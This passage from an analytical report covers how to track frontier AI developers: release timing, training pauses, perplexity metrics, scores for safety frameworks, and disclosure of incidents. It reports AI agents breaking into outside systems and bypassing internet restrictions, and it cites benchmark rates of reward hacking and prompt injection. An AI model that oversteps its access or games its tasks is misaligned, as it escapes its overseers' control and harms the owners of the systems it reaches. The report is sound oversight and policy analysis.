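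Staff statements and leaks can supply dates that no other source does, but they can be unreliable. Amodei's remark about Mythos came months late and makes his company look good. Leaks can also conflict, as they did over Claude 3.5 Opus. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that large training runs were disappointing, while SemiAnalysis wrote that this model's run had gone well.

### Release dates as evidence

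When a company responds quickly to a rival's release, we can infer something about what it already had. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only four weeks after GPT-5.1, and suggested that Google's success with Gemini 3 had hurried it. Pretraining, the first round of training, can take months, so OpenAI must have had most of GPT-5.2 ready when Gemini 3 came out. But it could have been improving an existing model until the last week rather than holding back a finished one.

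Some commentators think US developers do keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival catches up. Their best example is from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the 16th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days. Opus 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) concludes that the sequence fits this theory but that no public evidence confirms it.

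The sequence could have happened by chance, with nobody holding anything back. ARC Prize Foundation published scores for Opus 5 on 24 July, so the gap was at most about eight days. Amar Ujala counted 44 new models from four US developers between January and mid-November, which implies that about two-thirds of eight-day periods would include at least one release. The release of Gemini 3.6 Flash is therefore very weak evidence that anything was held back. New leaders are rarer. The ECI had 17 in the 28 months to June 2026, and at that rate about 15 percent of eight-day periods would include one. That is unusual enough to be interesting, but this case is a poor test because people noticed it for its striking timing.

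Kimi K3 also hadn't taken the lead. Taboga reports that it ranked third on the index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It put more pressure on a model lower in Anthropic's range, Claude Opus 4.8, because it scored about as well and cost 35 percent less to run on the whole index. This gave Anthropic a good reason to replace Opus 4.8 soon, and may have led it to bring a planned release forward by a few days.

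A better test would be to list every strong release by a rival and compare the number of new US models in the two weeks before with the number in the two weeks after. If the counts were similar, the reserve theory would have little support. Internal records could confirm the theory for a single model if they showed that it had passed its tests and that managers then chose to wait for a competitor. The Mythos case is weaker evidence because, although Anthropic held back a very capable model for months, its stated reason was danger.

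### What a pause actually stops

Headlines use "pause" for quite different decisions. The main ones of 2026 were:

| Made public | Company | What stopped | Kind of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models near release; the largest planned run; many research jobs related to Astra | Training and internal use |
| By 1 September | Anthropic | Cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Training and testing |
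| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Training and internal use |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| 26 October and 30 November | Anthropic | Start of its next pretraining run, moved from November to January | Training |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some frontier models | Release |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research for 14 days | Internal use |

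Reinforcement learning trains a model through practice, rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. The Free Press Journal describes OpenAI's August pause, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Both pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models broke into outside systems. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes OpenAI's wider pause in September.

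When a developer halts a release, it still has the model, so the gap between what it has and what the public can see grows. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. From then until GPT-6.2 came out in November, a public ranking would probably have understated what OpenAI could build, and it would have been a mistake to treat the shelved model as a failure.

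Halting training delays a company's future models but doesn't affect the ones it already has. Stopping internal use of models can slow research immediately, especially where models do much of the work. OpenAI's September pause may therefore have caused the largest setback of these decisions, and People Matters reports that the company acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. The size of the setback depends on how long each part of the pause lasted.

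Anthropic described three of its halts in one essay, and news reports led with different ones. WPXI ran an Associated Press report titled *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, while Scripps News published *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Someone who read only one of these headlines could easily record the wrong event.

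Anthropic's training delay will last at least six weeks. Amodei attributed it to work on security and alignment, not to any incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to this work. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks corresponds to only about 1.6 points on the ECI trend, and the 90 percent interval for a single model can be almost six points wide, so outsiders probably won't be able to see the delay in Anthropic's scores.

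Outsiders can't check the dates either, because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule or will see the run begin. The best evidence of a delay is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which disclosed one of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic could face legal action over a false statement in the prospectus, so there very likely was a delay. The essay of 30 November was therefore about a delay already disclosed, not a second one.

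Even a genuine delay may slow Anthropic less than its length suggests. Smaller research projects will continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and Anthropic can use the waiting chips for other work. If its researchers find a better training method in the meantime, the January run could produce a stronger model than a November run would have. The effect of the 14-day limit on using new models for capability research is even harder to assess, because Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work and are exempt.

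### What OpenAI's perplexity figures show

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its models' performance at the end of pretraining, which developers normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave results from GPT-3.5 onwards and argued that all developers should report the same measure.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how good these predictions are. For a text of N tokens:

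log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a coin toss. Lower values are better, and perfect prediction would give a log-perplexity of zero.

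The text must be one the model didn't see in training. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts the main figures, assuming the usual natural logarithms. "Typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | OpenAI's description |
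|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began producing major results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Expected to bring further new capabilities |

Many tokens in code are easy to guess, so a large improvement on the hard tokens can improve the average only slightly. This may be why the changes look small for such different models. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value, and Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear below 0.70.

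Thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. A practical reason, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that a pretraining run large enough to continue the old trend would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for months.

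The figures improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and more computing power, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. The last point on the chart is the most valuable for trackers because it shows an internal model scoring clearly better than GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had released only days before. Direct evidence of the gap between a company's public and internal models is rare, but this evidence covers only pretraining, and OpenAI may change or drop the model before release.

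The measurements may be unreliable. The test text is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the company did not correct for the change, part of the curve could be an artefact. Toby Ord, a researcher who studies AI trends, has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

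### Comparing perplexity across developers

Tokenizers are also the main obstacle to comparing companies. For example, developer A's tokenizer might split a one-million-byte file into 250,000 tokens, and its model might have a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token. Developer B's tokenizer splits the same file into 200,000 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.95. B's model predicted the file better despite its higher log-perplexity, because it had fewer tokens to predict. Multiplying log-perplexity by the number of tokens gives a total loss of 190,000 for B and 200,000 for A.

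Dividing the total by the number of bytes, and by ln 2 to convert it to bits, gives bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how each company divides up its text. A scores 0.289 and B scores 0.274.

The companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI's code would be a poor common standard, because OpenAI's models may have learned from similar code and rivals' models would not have. An independent body could hold several secret texts, such as code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, and run each company's model on them at the same stage of training. It would need to replace any text that leaked.

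In one direct comparison, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Microsoft is not far behind in pretraining, but it doesn't show whether the company can turn its pretrained model into an equally good product.

Anthropic had published no such figures by the end of November. Readers can infer little from its silence, because US securities rules restrict what it can say until 14 December and, as thezvi notes, investors could ask why a newly released number was missing from the prospectus.

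### Limits based on capability

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none will pass until they can monitor their models better, and he suggests a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. He did not specify the level, how to measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out, citing Reuters.

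On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into company policy. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. People Matters reports that they called perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ and wanted the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. They set no number or date.

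A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. Reasoning raises a model's capability without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stop at the agreed value and keep improving the model by other means, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Equal reductions in perplexity also matter more as models approach the lowest achievable value, which nobody knows. Perplexity could still work as an early warning, because a developer can measure it before building a product or choosing which dangerous abilities to test.

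In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Amodei (2026) prefers laws to agreements between companies. Under his plan, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of models that passed them without matching safeguards. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors. Like OpenAI, Amodei proposed no threshold values, and he described Anthropic's measures as experiments.

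His plan would also require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally. If companies had to send those assessments to a regulator, the regulator would know when training and internal use began. Outsiders now have to guess those dates from leaks, prospectuses and the timing of releases.

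## Tracking safeguards and incidents

Most evidence about safeguards comes from the developers themselves, so anyone comparing developers has to separate what each company has promised, what it reports having done, and what someone else has checked.

### Promises, reports and checks

In its first safety framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits, in its online log of changes to the framework, that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late. Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, though Anthropic thought this made little difference. A record of this safeguard would list the promise and the report, but its column for outside checks would be empty because Anthropic was reviewing itself.

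Outsiders can most easily check the behaviour of released models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this benchmark, giving way within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time. Google had one of the worst results on one benchmark and the best on the other, so it makes sense to record verified results by model as well as by company.

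Tests like these reveal little about safeguards inside the company, such as protection of the weights against theft or monitoring of what staff do with unreleased models. Checking those safeguards requires an auditor with access to the company. Expert reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

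### Coding documents against fixed questions

To compare promises, a tracker uses a fixed list of questions, looks for the answers in every company's documents, and saves a quotation with each answer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a good source of questions, such as whether the company says when it would halt development, how often it will test, whether it will try to bring out a model's full ability, and who oversees compliance. METR describes the policies without scoring them, which avoids arguments about how to weight their differences but leaves readers to judge how much each one matters.

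Language models can now do much of the reading. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. A language model coded each relevant passage, and people checked every classification. The researchers also emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The sample included only publicly listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private when it was drawn up.

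Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk that its documents don't mention, or fail to manage one that they do. When a document doesn't mention a safeguard, a tracker should therefore write "not mentioned" rather than "absent".

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

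- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached a limit.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards against theft, misuse and misaligned behaviour, and checks that they still work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits and what the public learns.

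Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. The possible scores on a criterion are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 means the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate.

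| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
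| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point only because of its governance score. On the average of the other three dimensions, OpenAI would lead by 33 percent to 29 percent. G42, an Emirati company, came third, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

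The low scores partly reflect the standard, which comes from industries with decades of practice. To see what is possible today, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the same weights. A company with all the best clauses would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Copying would not produce a good score on finding unknown risks, where nine of the twelve companies scored zero and the rest scored no more than 10 percent.

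### Where the AI Safety Index disagrees

The latest edition of the index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and is much broader. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that people might not be able to control), governance, and information sharing. The evidence includes benchmark results, lawsuits, news reports, published research, and answers to a questionnaire that five of the companies returned.

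Seven experts graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. The Future of Life Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. It converted the grades to numbers, with A+ worth 4.3 and F worth zero, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. The overall grade is the average of the six domains, so the four indicators of existential safety together count as much as the ten of information sharing.

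| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Not rated |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not rated |
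| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not rated |

The numerical scores are worth recording along with the letter grades, because the letters can be inconsistent. In one place the index gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28, although a C+ starts at 2.3.

Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second under both methods. Google DeepMind and Meta are almost level in the SaferAI study but far apart in the index. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with explaining how its models could lead to a catastrophe, and mark Google DeepMind down for wording that leaves it free to do nothing. The index also counts research, outside testing and harm to users. Google DeepMind does better than Meta on the first two, and reviewers criticised Meta for its record on children's safety.

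The two companies also swap ranks in the index's scores for frameworks alone, although the indicators for that domain come from SaferAI. The panel could weigh those indicators differently, and it considered newer evidence, up to 3 June 2026, by which time several companies had revised their frameworks. The SaferAI study used Anthropic's May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since replaced.

Companies without a framework also fare differently in the two ratings. Mistral promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one but had not done so. The SaferAI researchers rated only published frameworks, so they left Mistral out of their table, while it came last in the index. Someone who saw only the SaferAI table would find Cohere at the bottom and might not realise that other companies had written no framework.

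### Do good documents mean good practice?

Companies can earn a good score on these ratings by writing good documents, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues largely accept. The scores will be too low for a developer with careful practices and a thin framework, and too high for one that ignores its own detailed commitments. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A commitment may also be weak even if the company keeps it. A developer can get credit for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that models would reach it too late.

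The researchers reply that they chose practices companies ought to describe in public. On this view, a vague framework is a fault in itself, because nobody can hold a company to something it never wrote down. They add that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which companies have a misleading score.

This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of how firmly companies have committed themselves, but not as a measure of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns that the index's grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The index relies less on promises than the scores do, since it includes test results and known harms. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

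Legal penalties could make developers more likely to keep their promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a developer's own framework. That is a small sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue, and the threat of fines could lead developers to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to breach.

### Following a policy from one version to the next

Any score applies to only one version of a document. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published eight versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, four of them that year. A tracker should save a copy of each version, since companies can take old ones down, and compare the versions clause by clause. The tracker should then label each commitment as added, strengthened, weakened, removed or unchanged, and record the company's stated reason for any change.

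Changes of a word or two can matter. Google DeepMind once wrote that the safety case for a model "will be updated" in light of new tests, but the next version said it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The timing of a change can matter too. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI gave no explanation. The timing is a good reason to ask whether xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, though it doesn't prove that it did.

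The biggest change so far came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates, but its list has none for this one, which was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new texts by subject. Some of what they found can be coded like this:

| Commitment | Before | Version 3.0 | Label |
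|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if Anthropic can't keep risks acceptable | Implied promise with an escape clause | Gone | Removed |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by a state | Promised for more capable models | Recommendation to the whole industry | Weakened |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Promised | Promised whatever rivals do | Unchanged or firmer |
| Report on overall risk | None | Every three to six months | Added |

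Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

One of the index's reviewers thought that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, also disliked the change at first, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the new risk reports, but noted that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

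The table is compatible with both views. The promise became weaker, but no existing safeguard became weaker on the day of the change. The wording also doesn't reliably predict conduct, since Anthropic paused some of its training later in 2026 without having pledged to do so. The score for promises should go down, but the record of what Anthropic does should change only when there is evidence that it has acted differently.

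Headlines such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) need the same care. The article reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The four companies changed different texts at different times, so each needs its own entry.

Old versions of a policy also put a company's compliance in context. Anthropic missed its three-month testing interval by three days, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be true, but someone who read only the newer policy would think the company tests on schedule and not know that it had doubled the time allowed.

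### Why recent incident counts are too low

Incidents show how safeguards work in practice, but outsiders often hear about them months later. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, and the government received no report of it for 84 days.

| Developer | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | 10 September, in a report to the Australian government | 84 days |
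| Anthropic | From April 2026 | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed several incidents | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Google | May 2026 | September, when Google confirmed it | 93–152 days |

A tracker counting incidents on 29 July would have recorded none of these for April, May or June. The delays also affected the index. Anthropic's first incident and Google's happened before the index's evidence cutoff on 3 June, but neither company had acknowledged its incident by then, so they could not affect the grades.

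Suppose that ten incidents happen every month, and that one of them becomes public by the end of that month and two more in each following month until all are known. On 1 December the record would contain ten incidents for June, nine for July, seven for August, five for September, three for October and one for November. On a chart, safety would appear to have improved greatly, although the rate of incidents had not changed.

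Epidemiologists face the same problem with late reports of disease, and correct for it by dividing the count by the share of cases they expect to have heard about:

estimated incidents = incidents disclosed so far / share normally disclosed by this time

For October this gives 3 / 0.3 = 10, the right answer. The method is unreliable when counts are small. If there had by chance been one or five disclosures for October instead of three, the estimate would have been about 3 or 17. For November each disclosure adds ten to the estimate, so it would be better to mark that month as incomplete and publish no figure.

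The share of incidents normally disclosed is also hard to estimate. A record compiled on 1 December can include a September incident only if it was disclosed within 91 days. Delays for recent months will therefore look short, as if companies were becoming more open. A tracker can avoid this by using only incidents from a year or more ago, but companies' habits may have changed since then. The three cases in the table are far too few to calculate a correction, and a correction for late disclosure would still miss incidents that companies never disclose.

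### More disclosures, better or worse conduct?

The number of incidents a developer discloses depends on how many happen, how many it notices and how many of those it chooses to report. Suppose developer A has 20 incidents, notices 16 and discloses 12, while developer B has 40, notices 10 and discloses 2. B appears six times as safe as A, although it had twice as many incidents and missed most of them.

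Counts can also jump because a company has looked harder. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July covered incidents going back to April, so a chart by date of disclosure would show a spike in July. Plotting incidents by the date they happened avoids this. Usage matters too, since a developer that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents even if each agent is safer. Few developers publish enough about how long their agents run for anyone to calculate an incident rate.

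A more useful record has separate dates for when an incident happened, when the developer noticed it, when it told those affected and when the public found out. The 84 days in the Australian case could reflect slow monitoring, if OpenAI didn't notice the access until September, or slow reporting to the government, if it knew in June. Legal deadlines usually address only slow reporting. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell California about it.

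The record should also include who first noticed each incident. A long list may be a sign of good monitoring if the developer found most of the incidents itself and told the people affected within days, whereas a short list is more worrying if victims or journalists found most of them.

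## How developers use knowledge of rivals in their own risk decisions

Developers also track one another's safeguards, and some account for rivals in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework lets it relax a safeguard if a competitor has released something dangerous without comparable protection. Anthropic's policy requires it to slow down if it has a clear lead. Both provisions rely on the difference between absolute and marginal risk.

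Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from a system, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the harm a system adds, given the systems that others already offer or soon will. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in absolute terms about misaligned models. It claims, without referring to other developers, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that their known misalignment should cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. A marginal argument would be that anyone who wanted to misuse Claude could get the same help elsewhere.

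### When Anthropic must analyse its competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was apparently still current in early December. It may be revised, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic is considering changes to preserve human control over AI development.

In each risk report, Anthropic has to describe the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must add a competitive landscape analysis only if it has concluded that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it is relying partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It then has to cover four subjects:

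- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is separate from the shareholders and can appoint directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report. The policy doesn't define "major," so Anthropic could rely partly on marginal risk, publish the analysis, and still leave the decision to the two executives.

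Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it thinks the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

### Anthropic's three competitor commitments

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | As needed, until it succeeds or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
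| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell | As needed, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

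The appendix does not specify who decides whether one of these situations exists. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting it. The board can change the policy, including the appendix, after consulting the trust.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says a leader at this level of capability should make a strong argument that attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover threats from insiders, including the chief executive, and from the models themselves.

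Anthropic's two commitments that can require a delay apply only when it leads with no close competitor or when every close competitor is careful. If even one close competitor is careless, neither applies. Anthropic is probably in this situation, since Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and no company scored above a C+ in the latest AI Safety Index.

The commitment to copy better safeguards is weaker, but it already applies because it doesn't depend on anyone having a highly capable model. Outside tests can help trigger it. If Gray Swan's tracker showed that a rival's models resisted prompt injection much better than Claude, Anthropic would have a reason to find out why. The test result alone wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic would also need to know which safeguard made the difference and what drawbacks it had.

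### Has Anthropic built a highly capable model?

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Models reach the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further.

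Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its compute and triples what it gets from each unit of compute. Its effective compute grows ninefold in a year and 81-fold in two, so it would need 81-fold growth in a single year to meet the definition. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't think that model had met the threshold. So Anthropic may not yet have a highly capable model, but the commitment for a leader also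 covers one that it "will imminently develop." The filing gives no date for the future models, so even this half of the condition is open to argument.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a close judgement for months. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the required two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the fuller report that METR published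 alongside its review and thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by November.

Competition also makes Anthropic's judgement hard to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things, and Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore can't see much of the evidence for whether the competitor commitments apply.

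Even if Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, its policy would require a delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, which by its definition is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is also developing a stronger model. The two companies' thresholds differ, so OpenAI's rating doesn't show that it is about to reach Anthropic's, but it makes clear evidence that it isn't very unlikely. Anthropic's delay of its next training run therefore looks voluntary. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

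Crossing the threshold has one consequence that doesn't depend on rivals. If redactions to a risk report covering a highly capable model would prevent readers from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must give a nearly unredacted version to outside reviewers who can publish their criticism.

### OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from an absolute standard. OpenAI will not deploy a model at its High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements for that type of capability. It would have to meet four conditions:

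1. It rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The statement sounds worse alone than in context, because OpenAI gave the conditions for doing so immediately afterward.

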